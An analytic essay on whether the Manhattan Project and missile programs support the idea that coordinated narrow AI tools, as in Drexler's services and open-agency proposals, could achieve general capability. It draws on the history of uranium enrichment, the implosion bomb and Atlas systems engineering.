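# The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Other State Megaprojects as Evidence About Coordinated AI Tools

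## The argument from megaprojects to AI tools

A megaproject is a very large, expensive program with one declared goal that a state runs or funds and many organizations carry out. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Their workers ranged from theoretical physicists to seamstresses, and nobody on either project could have produced the result alone or explained all of it.

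Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see these megaprojects as a precedent. If a government could land people on the Moon by coordinating many thousands of human specialists, perhaps it could coordinate many specialized AI systems to do nearly anything that intelligence can do, without building a general AI agent. Such an agent would be a single system that makes plans in every domain and acts on them, possibly against its makers' wishes. The appeal is mostly about safety, because a collection of tools might bring the same benefits without that risk.

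Whether history supports the idea depends on how megaprojects joined people's work. Engineers call much of that job systems engineering, which means dividing a complex product into parts, specifying how the parts must fit, and checking that the whole performs as required. The integrator is the person, office or firm responsible for making the separately built parts work together. An interface is the boundary where two parts or two teams meet, together with the written agreement on what passes across it.

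A wall socket is an everyday interface. A kettle manufacturer and an electrician can work without meeting or knowing each other's trade, because a standard fixes the shape of the pins, the voltage and the largest current the circuit will carry. An American kettle plugged into a European socket through a plug adapter will draw nearly four times its intended power, because the adapter fits the pins to the socket but doesn't change the voltage. Much of an integrator's job is catching such mismatches before the parts are used together.

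A narrow AI tool is an AI system that performs one bounded kind of task, possibly far better than people, and does not pursue goals of its own. The standard examples are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A tool portfolio is a collection of such tools that one organization directs toward shared goals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, does not count AlphaGo or AlphaFold as superintelligent because each excels in only one domain. It requires a superintelligent system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, an effort that resembles a megaproject. A tool portfolio that could match Apollo on any problem a government chose would fall just short of that standard.

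### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, has given the argument its fullest form. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as an expanding set of services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than as a mind. Drexler argues that superhuman competence already exists in organizations, which employ many individuals with different knowledge on different tasks. He expects AI to develop similarly, partly because of how learning works. Organic chemistry and financial management hardly depend on each other, so different learners can acquire them in parallel. A company would also gain little by merging the chemist's daily work with the accountant's. Even coordinating a chemical plant, he argues, requires only a little of the specialists' knowledge. His argument depends heavily on this last claim, because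 if integration is just another specialty, no single mind needs to contain all the others.

His evidence from machines is weaker. He cites a 2017 translation system where one component sends fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts had the same design and specialized during training, without anyone assigning their specialties. So division of labor can help inside an AI system. But these experts learned together, inside one network and on one task, and nobody had to specify how they would work together. Coordinating parts that different firms build separately is harder.

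Drexler explains how narrow services could add up to general intelligence by picturing a space of all possible tasks, in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, and broader services cover larger regions. To match a job to a tool, software represents the job and every available tool as vectors (long lists of numbers) and picks the tools whose vectors are nearest to the job's. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already ran searches of this kind across billions of products and customers. If no tool covers the job, the system turns to a slower, more resource-intensive service that trains a new one, and behind that to services that carry out AI research. In Drexler's account, generality belongs to the whole system, including its ability to make new tools, so a fixed set of tools would not be general however large it was.

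In 2023 the picture acquired something like an organization chart. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, contrasts a unitary agent, which holds its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out, with an "open agency" that separates those jobs:

- People supply the goal, as a request to several AI models, which propose competing plans. Most of the plans go in the bin.
- Other models criticize and compare the proposals, and help people select one.
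- Separate systems carry out the steps, each with a schedule and a budget.
- Independent monitors check the results, so that the plan can change.

Drexler now calls this an agency architecture, which divides planning, choosing, acting and checking among separate AI systems and people, much as human institutions divide such work. He grants that one system is enough to drive a car. His examples of tasks for an agency are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug, all of which require many skills over a long time.

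*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay in which Drexler sums up two years of writing on AI, describes how institutions divide work into planning, deciding, executing and reviewing. He says that nobody involved understands all of the work and that "no unified agent controls the whole", yet people still get spacecraft to the Moon. He claims that AI systems could fill every one of these roles at a superhuman level and that people could still steer the result. He argues that a bounded task gives a system no reason to grab resources, and that planners, critics and monitors with opposed roles would find it hard to collude. Trust would then depend on the structure, and not every component would have to be reliable.

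Drexler's remark about the Moon is one sentence long, and he does not follow it with any history. It also contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. An organization in which no one understands everything might still have a small office that understands enough of the whole to overrule everyone else. If Apollo had such an office, it would be a weaker precedent for an agency without one.

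### General models in narrow roles

Events have complicated the 2019 version. Drexler points out that the report came out one month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text and can then attempt many different tasks). *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he had neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had left its readers imagining that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task.

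The objection describes the technology correctly. The leading systems of 2026 are general models, and the recent AI feats that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

Drexler replied in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) that generality is itself becoming a specialty. Large models would interpret the request, keep track of the context and direct smaller specialists, much as a prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract, directs its suppliers. He backs this with a calculation about cost. The computing needed to train a model grows with the number of its parameters (the adjustable values inside it), N, multiplied by the amount of training text, D. The best amount of text itself grows in proportion to N, so

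C ∝ N × D and D ∝ N, which gives C ∝ N².

The computing that trains one model of 500 billion parameters would therefore train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together, the 10,000 small models would have a hundred times as many parameters as the large one. The calculation leaves out the expertise needed to make good specialists and the effort of coordinating them. Drexler concedes that these requirements have so far held the approach back, but he expects AI assistance to reduce both.

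The reply saves the division of labor but weakens the case for narrow tools. Drexler had already warned in 2023 that dividing labor does not mean dividing competence, because an open agency is a set of roles, and large models of any capability could fill all of them. His proposal therefore avoids the need for a general agent, but not necessarily for general models. Arguing for a portfolio of entirely narrow tools requires a stronger claim than Drexler's, and megaprojects would be most striking as evidence for that stronger claim.

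### Bureaucracies as machines, and tools as policy

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, treats all three as related kinds of artificial intelligence. In his account, each reduces the world to narrow inputs (digital bits, entries on forms, prices) and finds patterns in more of them than any individual mind could handle, without understanding causes. If he is right, states have been running artificial intelligences with narrow parts for centuries.

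But Danzig says that only the lower levels of a bureaucracy work this way, and that supervisors higher up can add conceptual thought. He also held that machines could not form concepts as people do, which is hard to maintain now that AI systems produce original mathematical proofs. Even if machines can form concepts, someone or something near the top still has to think about whatever the forms leave out.

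Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes AI tools as a policy. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he argues that governments should close off AI that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable, and encourage systems that lack at least one of these properties. Referring to Drexler, he argues that developers could combine such systems into composites that are both very general and very capable, even though no single component is both. He wants the United States to abandon the idea of a "Manhattan project" for general AI and launch an "Apollo project" for trustworthy systems. The project would fund security mechanisms on chips, mathematical proofs that features such as an off-switch work, verifiably secure software, and AI for science.

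Aguirre draws on Apollo for its scale and government backing. He does not argue that Apollo shows how narrow parts add up to general capability, and one of his own examples makes that argument harder to defend. He notes that driving looks like a narrow task, but a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough to be safe. A job can therefore be clearly defined within an organization and still require broad knowledge.

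*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the analogy with megaprojects as an intuition for why a team of specialized language models can beat a generalist, as a team of human specialists does on a complex engineering project. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) see a danger in the analogy, because a "patchwork" general intelligence could emerge from a network of less capable agents without anyone planning or noticing it. They also admit that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial. That seems correct, and it applies to states as well. A government full of people can already pursue almost any goal, so the claim about tools is interesting only if the tools do most of the work, including much of the work of combining their results.

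### Four premises

Put in a form that history can test, the argument has four premises.

1. Megaprojects reliably reach broad goals.
2. The people who took part in them were narrow specialists.
3. Method joined their work, and no general mind was needed to do it.
4. The method still works when AI systems replace the people.

The first three premises imply that narrow workers and a method are enough to reach broad goals. With the fourth premise, the same follows for narrow AI tools. A state that could afford the tools and run the method could then pursue any broad goal it chose, which is roughly what general capability means. No single tool would have this capability, just as no single NASA engineer could fly to the Moon.

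The argument has a gap at the word "whatever". Each megaproject had one goal and took years to reach it. A list of such successes supports a claim of general capability only if the method can also move from one goal to the next at a tolerable speed, which Drexler's tool-making services are meant to make possible. The focus on a state is also an addition, since Drexler holds that automated research is compatible with one dominant center or with many independent groups. He also distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from "superpowers", which an actor has only while its rivals lack them. A sound argument from megaprojects would show that a state could have supercapabilities and leave open whether it could dominate anyone.

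A small economic model shows how narrow people can make a capable whole. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, imagine coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the reverse scores. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills,

L = 2 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the team's average scores for coding and writing. The formula punishes weakness in either skill. A coder alone gets 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 and 5, and its competence is 5. A machine that scored 4 at each task would beat every one of these people singly and still fall short of the team's competence.

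Competence is only half of the model. The other half is coordination, c, which determines the team size at which output per worker peaks:

m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1.

For coders and writers, with c at 0.75, the best size is six. Adding a coordinator who is poor at both tasks but has a c of 0.97 raises it to seven. These numbers are invented, but a best size of 10,000 would require an average c of about 0.9998, well above even the coordinator's. If real organizations behave at all like this, then either megaprojects found methods that made ordinary people coordinate extraordinarily well, which would support the argument, or governments paid to run them far past their most efficient size, which would give it little support.

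Each premise can fail for a different reason. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both succeeded, so citing only those two shows little about how reliably such projects work. The specialists may have been much less narrow than their job titles, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo's objection to Drexler applies here. The results that the manuals credit to method may have come from a few people with an unusually wide view. And AI systems may not work together as people do; Imas and colleagues judge that current models are still fairly poor at coordinating.

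Five questions, put to each program, bring the evidence to bear on these doubts.

- Who divided the work? If the division itself took broad understanding, the narrowness of the resulting jobs proves less.
- Who held the whole, and how much of it did they understand?
- How did the program absorb surprises? Planners can set money aside for a known risk. They cannot do that for unforeseeable uncertainty, which is ignorance of what could go wrong at all, and a worker who keeps strictly to an assigned task may be the last to notice it.
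- How long did it take, counting the years of research and the industries that existed before the official start?
- What failed, and did the fault lie inside a part, at an interface, or with the people in charge?

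## The Manhattan Project: several routes to the bomb at once

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes a nucleus of the right kind, the nucleus breaks in two and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Material that can sustain this chain reaction is called fissile, and the smallest amount that keeps the reaction going is the critical mass. To build a bomb, the Manhattan Project had to make enough fissile material and design a weapon that would bring a critical mass together fast enough to explode.

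Two materials looked usable in a bomb. One, uranium-235, makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about one percent heavier, so no chemical process will separate them. The other, plutonium, forms from uranium-238 inside a nuclear reactor, and chemists can extract it because it is a different element. But nobody had built a reactor of any size, and according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the extraction plant would have to operate at about a billion times the scale of the laboratory experiment.

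For uranium, physicists had four main methods of separation in view:

- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. In 1940 a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram.
- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often.
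- A centrifuge spins the gas, and the heavier molecules drift outward.
- Thermal diffusion puts a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter part collects near the hot wall and rises.

The project also had two serious designs for the weapon. The gun design uses ordinary explosive to fire one piece of fissile material into another, and it drew on long experience with artillery. The implosion design surrounds a core with explosives that squeeze it inward from every side at once, which nobody had ever built a device to do.

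### Groves and his contractors

Until mid-1942, scientists ran the work through committees under Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office. Then the Army took over construction, and in September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge. Within two days, Groves had secured a site in Tennessee that his predecessor was still studying. A small Military Policy Committee oversaw him, with Bush as chair and members from the Army and Navy. The Nuclear Museum describes it as "a sort of board of directors".

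Groves's own organization designed very little. It bought land, set deadlines and hired companies and universities to do the rest.

| Site | Task | Main organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Electromagnetic separation | Stone & Webster (builder), Tennessee Eastman (operator), Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley |
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion | Kellex (designer), Union Carbide (operator), Columbia University |
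| S-50, Oak Ridge | Thermal diffusion, from 1944 | H. K. Ferguson (builder), after a Navy design |
| X-10, Oak Ridge | Trial reactor | DuPont, Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium production | DuPont |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapon design | University of California, under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer |

The most delicate working relationship on the plutonium route was between the Chicago physicists, who understood reactors, and DuPont, a chemical company with experience in building and running factories. DuPont agreed to work for one dollar above its costs, and made its engineer Crawford Greenewalt in effect the integrator for plutonium, responsible for coordinating its plans with the laboratory's. DuPont's engineers favored a reactor cooled with helium, while the physicists came to favor water. In February 1943 Greenewalt reluctantly chose the water-cooled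 design because he feared that the helium compressors would arrive late and that the helium reactor's shell would leak. The choice required unusual breadth for a specialist, since he had to follow an argument in physics and also know what American industry could deliver by a certain date.

### An estimate good to a factor of ten

On October 5, 1942, less than three weeks after his appointment, Groves met the Chicago scientists and asked how accurately they had estimated the fissile material needed for one bomb. He expected a margin of error of 25 or 50 percent. They calmly told him the estimate was probably right to within a factor of ten. If they estimated a hundred pounds of plutonium, the true figure could be anything from ten pounds to a thousand. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for between ten and a thousand guests. The management scholar Sylvain Lenfle (2011)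 takes the scene from Groves's memoirs in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*.

An error of that size would ruin any ordinary plan, because a plant that made enough material for one bomb a month if the lowest estimate was right would take more than eight years per bomb if the highest was. The estimates also kept changing. That autumn Oppenheimer's group of theorists concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as physicists had thought six months earlier, and in July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that the requirement had tripled.

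On the same day, Groves told the same Chicago scientists to settle on a reactor design within a week rather than wait for better physics. He said that a wrong decision was better than none, and that they should pursue more than one design if none stood out.

### Building before knowing

Groves's instruction combined two policies. The first was the parallel approach, which means pursuing several solutions to a problem at once because nobody can tell which will work. James Conant, Bush's deputy, had argued for it in May 1942. The methods for producing fissile material then looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays might easily make some take six months or a year longer than others. Dropping a method early could therefore mean unknowingly discarding the fastest one.

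The record of expert rankings supports Conant. In July 1941 a British committee of distinguished physicists recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed plutonium, thermal diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge. Three of those four later helped produce the material for the bombs of 1945. The Americans did no better. The economist F. M. Scherer (2011) notes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

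The leaders dropped two of the four uranium methods. They set thermal diffusion aside early but had to return to it in 1944. The Military Policy Committee cancelled the centrifuge in November 1942, after its parts kept failing under vibration. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that small teams made centrifuges work after the war with fairly minor innovations, and that the centrifuges turned out to be about fifty times more efficient than the other methods. He thinks the wartime engineers committed too early to one basic design and then only tinkered with it. Still, a centrifuge plant might not have been ready by 1945 even if the leaders had continued the work.

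The second policy was concurrency, which means starting a later stage, such as building a factory, before finishing the research or design it depends on. A company would normally build a small pilot plant and learn from it before designing the large one, but Groves skipped the pilot stage for the uranium plants. On December 1, 1942, he told DuPont to begin designing and building for plutonium, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Builders broke ground for Y-12 a month before engineers settled its design. They started K-25's half-mile-long main building before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier to go inside it.

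Y-12 was built without a pilot plant, and its equipment failed repeatedly in the autumn of 1943. Vacuum tanks leaked, the magnets pulled them out of line, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils. In December Groves shut down the first "racetrack", an oval of magnets and tanks, and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would probably have exposed many of these faults, but it would also have taken time to build.

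None of it resembles what textbooks now recommend. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020) quotes Lenfle and his colleague Christoph Loch, who recall that experienced project managers in their seminars react with distaste when they hear how the bomb project ran. The managers had learned to finish and approve each phase before starting the next.

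### The arithmetic of parallel routes

A simple formula captures why parallel routes help. Suppose there are n independent routes, and each works with probability p. The chance that one of them fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each route independently has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with one route, 64% with two, 78% with three and 87% with four. The second route adds 24 percentage points, and the fourth adds fewer than 9.

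Economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, turned this into a theory of weapons development in the 1950s, and one of them, Richard Nelson, used the atomic bomb as an illustration. Scherer reworks another of Nelson's examples, about a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 it turns out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at once, then finishes a good one if it has one. Following Nelson's assumptions through, and charging $1 million for every month of waiting, gives these results:

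| Prototypes | Chance of a good one | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

The second prototype is worth more than it costs. The third is worth having only because the time it saves has monetary value, and the fourth isn't worth having. Lenfle reports that RAND reached a similar general conclusion, that the benefit of extra routes falls off quickly after three or four.

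Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out, which is to build prototypes one after another, stopping at the first good one or after three. That costs $80.4 million on average, less than any row of the table, but takes nearly 66 months. Parallel routes mainly save time, which suited Groves because he had plenty of money and the war might end before he finished.

Groves pursued parallel development much further than RAND would have advised. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommends parallel projects most strongly when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system, so that managers can drop the losers cheaply. Groves took his routes to full-sized factories. By Ord's figures, electromagnetic separation took 25 percent of the project's budget and gaseous diffusion another 27 percent.

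Projects outside atomic physics and outside the war faced the same underlying uncertainty. Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) drew on about fifty RAND case studies of mostly military projects. Of six fighter planes it examined more closely, four ended up with engines other than the planned ones. In nearly all the outstanding programs, the developers began with a loose definition of what they were building and tried several approaches to the hard problems.

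The formula has serious faults as a description of the Manhattan Project, though. One is that it treats each route to the bomb as a single gamble. Ord draws the project as a diagram in which some boxes are alternatives and others are all required, and every path through it needs both a material and a weapon that works with that material. If each has a 0.4 chance of success, a complete route has a chance of only 0.16, and two such routes together have a chance of 0.29. Six routes would be needed to match the 0.64 that the simple formula gives for two.

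The routes weren't independent either, because every separation plant relied on the same theorists' calculations of how much uranium a bomb required. If those calculations were too low, all the plants would fall short, however different their machinery.

The formula also assumes that the list of routes is fixed and that each route either succeeds or fails completely. Both assumptions proved false in 1944.

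### The plutonium gun fails

Los Alamos had initially given priority to the gun design. Most of the effort went into a plutonium gun, because plutonium was less familiar than uranium and a gun that worked with it would need only minor changes to work with uranium. Oppenheimer also assigned a small group to implosion as a backup.

In April 1944 the laboratory received its first reactor-made plutonium, from the trial reactor X-10 at Oak Ridge. Until then its scientists had worked with tiny samples from a particle accelerator at Berkeley. Plutonium nuclei occasionally split without being struck, a process called spontaneous fission, and this happened five times as often in the reactor's plutonium as in the earlier samples. The cause was a second form of the element, plutonium-240, which is produced when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron. As a former project chemist explains in the Nuclear Museum's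 *"Fat Man" Atomic Bomb*, plutonium-240 splits without needing a neutron to start it.

That meant the gun would not work. As the two pieces approached each other, a stray neutron from spontaneous fission would start the chain reaction too soon, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. The scientists repeated their measurements until July and got the same result.

Lenfle treats this as a case of unforeseeable uncertainty, which is slightly too strong. The laboratory had identified spontaneous fission as a possible problem early on and was measuring it. No one had expected the difference between two batches of what they had regarded as the same material.

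They might easily have found out later. Once Groves had chosen Hanford for the big reactors, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, saw no reason to build one at Oak Ridge as well, but DuPont's engineers insisted on a trial plant there. Without it, the first sizeable samples would probably have come from Hanford, which started production only at the end of September 1944. The warning reached Los Alamos months earlier because a contractor had kept part of the orderly procedure that Groves was trying to abandon.

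By July the project was about to have plutonium but had no weapon that could use it. The weapon it did have needed uranium, and the project had hardly any.

Oppenheimer gave up the plutonium gun carefully. On July 18 he wrote to Groves that the measurements were new and that he and his colleagues might have misread them. He therefore recommended that Los Alamos wind down its plutonium purification work in a way that would let it resume at any time in the next month with no more than a month lost. Within two weeks, he reorganized the laboratory around implosion. Robert Bacher led a new division for the physics of the weapon, George Kistiakowsky led another for explosives, and committees coordinated the two.

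The switch was possible because the backup, implosion, already had a group that had been working on it for over a year. The mathematician John von Neumann had considerably improved the group's ideas in the autumn of 1943. The uranium gun was also nearly finished, which freed people to work on implosion. The formula counts only the backup's own chance of success and leaves out the staff and knowledge that can move from one route to another.

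Gillier and Lenfle (2019) studied the implosion experiments in *Experimenting in the Unknown* and found that the scientists lacked adequate theory, suitable instruments and an existing organization suited to the job. According to Gillier's summary of the paper, the scientists had no hypotheses to test at first. They set off charges to see what would happen and drew ideas for both theory and the next test from the crude results, until it became almost impossible to tell whether theory or experiment had come first.

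A manager can give a bounded task to a specialist, or to a narrow tool, only when somebody already knows what the task is. For some months at Los Alamos, most of the work was finding the tasks. Oppenheimer settled the design only around the end of February 1945, and he persuaded a reluctant Groves to use scarce plutonium on a full test, which succeeded on July 16.

### Chaining the uranium plants

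Uranium enrichment was also in trouble throughout the same months. Y-12's output fell well below expectations, and its second stage needed a complete redesign. K-25 still had no reliable barrier. Neither plant looked able to produce enough highly enriched uranium (uranium with a much higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium) in time.

The project got help from thermal diffusion, a method it had repeatedly turned down. Philip Abelson had been developing it for the Navy, largely out of contact with the Army's effort. Successive reviews had ranked it low because it could not come near the enrichment a bomb requires. Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that a thermal diffusion plant could instead enrich uranium slightly and supply it to the other plants as a better starting material.

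Groves sent a group to look at Abelson's work and then gave H. K. Ferguson 90 days, from late September 1944, to bring into operation a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's. The new plant, S-50, took its steam from the power station Groves had built for K-25 and began producing early in 1945.

A committee at Oak Ridge then worked out how to connect the three plants. At first S-50 fed Y-12, and K-25 fed Y-12 as well when it started up in January 1945. In February the committee concluded that the best order would be S-50, then K-25, then Y-12, and K-25's performance in April confirmed it. The proportion of uranium-235 rose roughly as follows:

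1. Natural uranium entered S-50 at 0.7 percent and left at about 0.9 percent.
2. K-25 raised it to about 23 percent once the plant was running well.
3. Y-12 took it to more than 80 percent, enough for a bomb.

The middle step, K-25, shows most clearly why this helped. Y-12's machines could handle only so many atoms a day, whatever the mixture. Uranium-235, the kind they were meant to collect, made up one atom in 140 of natural uranium but nearly one in four of K-25's product, so over thirty times as much of it passed through the same machines.

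S-50's own contribution was much smaller. It raised the amount of uranium-235 in each kilogram of the next plant's feed by about a quarter, and Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* gives an estimate that it brought forward the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by one week. Lenfle writes that the decision to use thermal diffusion, and later gaseous diffusion, to feed Y-12 very probably saved the uranium route. That is plausible for gaseous diffusion at K-25, but one week is too small a gain to say the same of thermal diffusion at S-50.

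### Recombining instead of choosing

Lenfle's main conclusion is that theorists since Nelson had misread their favorite example, the Manhattan Project. They described parallel development as a race in which managers watch several entrants and eventually pick the winner. In 1944 Groves and Oppenheimer instead moved people from one route to another, added a route the project had previously rejected, and combined three competing processes into one. By the formula's criteria, every separation method had failed because none could do the whole job in time. The formula doesn't account for the success of the three methods in combination.

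The conclusion is sound, but Lenfle's chronology is too neat. He dates the end of pure competition to the crisis of mid-1944. In the US Department of Energy's account, Groves had already decided by late summer 1943 that K-25 would only partly enrich uranium and then supply it to Y-12, because the upper part of K-25 was proving too troublesome to build. The engineers revised K-25's target more than once. *K25 Operations Supplement 1*, part of the Army's official history of the project, records a design figure of 90 percent and a later one of 36 percent, and describes a plant whose operators could choose between producing more material and enriching it further. Combining the methods therefore began as a concession to construction problems, and the project's leaders saw its full value only gradually.

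Lenfle's explanation for why the enrichment plants could be combined is that the interface between them was almost perfect. Each plant took in uranium and put out uranium, differing only in concentration, so the committee could arrange them in whatever order worked best. It could not do this with uranium and plutonium, or with the gun and implosion, because half of one solution was useless to the other. A portfolio of AI tools would be as easy to rearrange wherever one tool's output was already the next tool's input, and much harder elsewhere.

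Joining the enrichment processes was harder than Lenfle suggests when he writes that they could be combined without modifying production. Y-12's engineers faced extensive redesign of tanks, doors and liners so that its first-stage machines could take K-25's slightly enriched product, and S-50 competed with K-25 for the output of one power station.

### Who was in a position to see it

The idea of feeding one plant's output into another is obvious once stated, and it needed no new physics. Yet the project employed some of the best physicists alive, and nearly all of them missed for a long time what thermal diffusion could contribute.

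Lawrence, who had developed the electromagnetic method from a laboratory instrument into the machines at Y-12, responded to each shortage by asking for more machines. Abelson knew what thermal diffusion could do but was outside the project, because Roosevelt had wanted the Army to run the bomb program and the Navy kept out of it. Reviewers with a wider view examined Abelson's work thoroughly early in 1943 and concluded that the Navy should expand it, but that it should not replace gaseous diffusion. Apparently no one asked the more useful question of whether thermal diffusion could be the first stage in a series of enrichment processes.

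Groves had authority over every plant, but he was not up to date on the Navy's research when Oppenheimer's letter arrived. (The Department of Energy dates the letter to late April 1944, Lenfle to June.) Oppenheimer was not responsible for separating uranium. He ran the laboratory that was waiting for the material, and it made no difference to him whose method produced it.

Lenfle concludes that this way of working requires a powerful management with a view of the whole effort, and he names Groves and Oppenheimer as two of the few people who had one. The episode supports a more modest version of that claim, because neither man saw everything. The decision required both Oppenheimer's knowledge and Groves's power to order a factory built in 90 days. Very few others could have made the connection, since secrecy had kept most of the workforce from knowing even what the factories were for.

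For thermal diffusion, Oppenheimer needed to know only roughly what each plant could take in, what it could put out, and how late the others were running, all of which would fit on a page. This is good evidence for Drexler's claim that coordinating specialists requires only a small part of what they know. The turn to implosion is evidence against it, because Oppenheimer had to make judgments that no page of figures would have settled: whether a doubtful measurement was right, whether a weapon without a theory could work within a year, and which of his scientists could make it work.

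In both cases, someone also had to look beyond an assigned task. The project's many committees conscientiously reviewed, compared and ranked the routes for years, but the suggestion to put thermal diffusion at the front of the chain came from a man whose job was to design the bomb.

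## The Atlas and Polaris missiles: systems engineering becomes a profession

In the mid-1950s the United States began two crash programs to put nuclear warheads on rockets. The Air Force's Atlas was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), meant to fly about 5,000 miles. The Navy's Polaris could fly more than a thousand miles from a submerged submarine. Much of what managers now learn as project management comes from these two programs.

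The aircraft maker Convair started work on Atlas in 1946. The Air Force canceled the project in 1948, but Convair continued it with its own money. Interest revived in 1953, when tests suggested that a hydrogen bomb would soon be light enough for a missile. In February 1954 a committee under John von Neumann recommended developing intercontinental ballistic missiles as fast as the technology allowed. That August, General Bernard Schriever took command of a new office in California to develop them.

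Simon Ramo (1999), in *NASA Oral History*, recalled that nearly everything had to improve tenfold. The engines had to be ten times bigger, the instruments ten times more accurate, and the structure ten times lighter for its load. Yet he thought organizing the work was a bigger problem than the technology. He had a stake in that view, because his firm did the organizing.

### Why Convair did not get the whole job

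Von Neumann's committee wanted an organization like the Manhattan Project's. Johnson (2002) writes in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation, 1945–1965* that Schriever thought the precedent had limited value because a missile combined more kinds of technology, many of them immature.

The Air Force usually hired one aircraft company as prime contractor and let it choose its suppliers. Convair expected that role, but Schriever objected that the company was keeping guidance and electronics for itself although it knew little about either. A prime contractor would also leave the Air Force with little leverage. Schriever's scientific advisers thought the whole aircraft industry was weak in recent physics, and the government could not hire the people it needed on civil service pay.

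Schriever split the work on Atlas among several companies. Convair built the airframe and assembled the missile, while others supplied the engines, guidance and nose cone under their own contracts with the Air Force. A new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, took charge of systems engineering and technical direction. It could give the other contractors technical orders, but from February 1955 the Air Force barred it from making hardware, because the aircraft companies feared a competitor that had seen inside all their businesses.

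The choice of firm was not entirely impartial, because Ramo-Wooldridge had run the daily work of von Neumann's committee, and Trevor Gardner, the official who hired it for that, was an old friend of Ramo's. Schriever also admired scientists, who he said "had a broader view", whereas engineers trained on a narrower track. His preference matters for the argument about AI tools because integration had become a specialty with its own contract, much as Drexler's account requires, but Schriever wanted people he considered unusually broad to do it.

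### What the integrator did each week

Ramo-Wooldridge's first big success came from studying how the missile's parts affected one another. The weight of the warhead and its nose cone determined the size of the whole rocket. The firm's engineers found that a blunt nose cone would heat up less during reentry than Convair's design and would cut the weight at the tip from about 7,000 pounds to 3,500. The missile could then shrink from 460,000 pounds to 240,000, or about 63 pounds for each pound saved at the tip, and needed three engines instead of five.

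The firm also found a better flight path for Titan, the backup missile Schriever was developing in parallel, and added 600 miles to its range. Schriever and Ramo-Wooldridge documented so many such catches because, as Johnson notes, both needed proof that the firm was worth having, and they had less reason to record what it missed.

The routine work was less glamorous:

- Every week the Air Force, Ramo-Wooldridge and the contractors filled in short status forms, with longer ones each month. One officer used them to update the master schedules on the walls of a guarded control room.
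- Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers checked the contractors' designs and calculations, ran some experiments of their own, and worked out mismatches between subsystems.
- Once a month the firm chaired a formal meeting with the contractors, kept the minutes, and followed up with written technical directives.
- On a monthly "Black Saturday", Schriever and his senior staff reviewed the whole program and assigned every problem raised to someone in the room.

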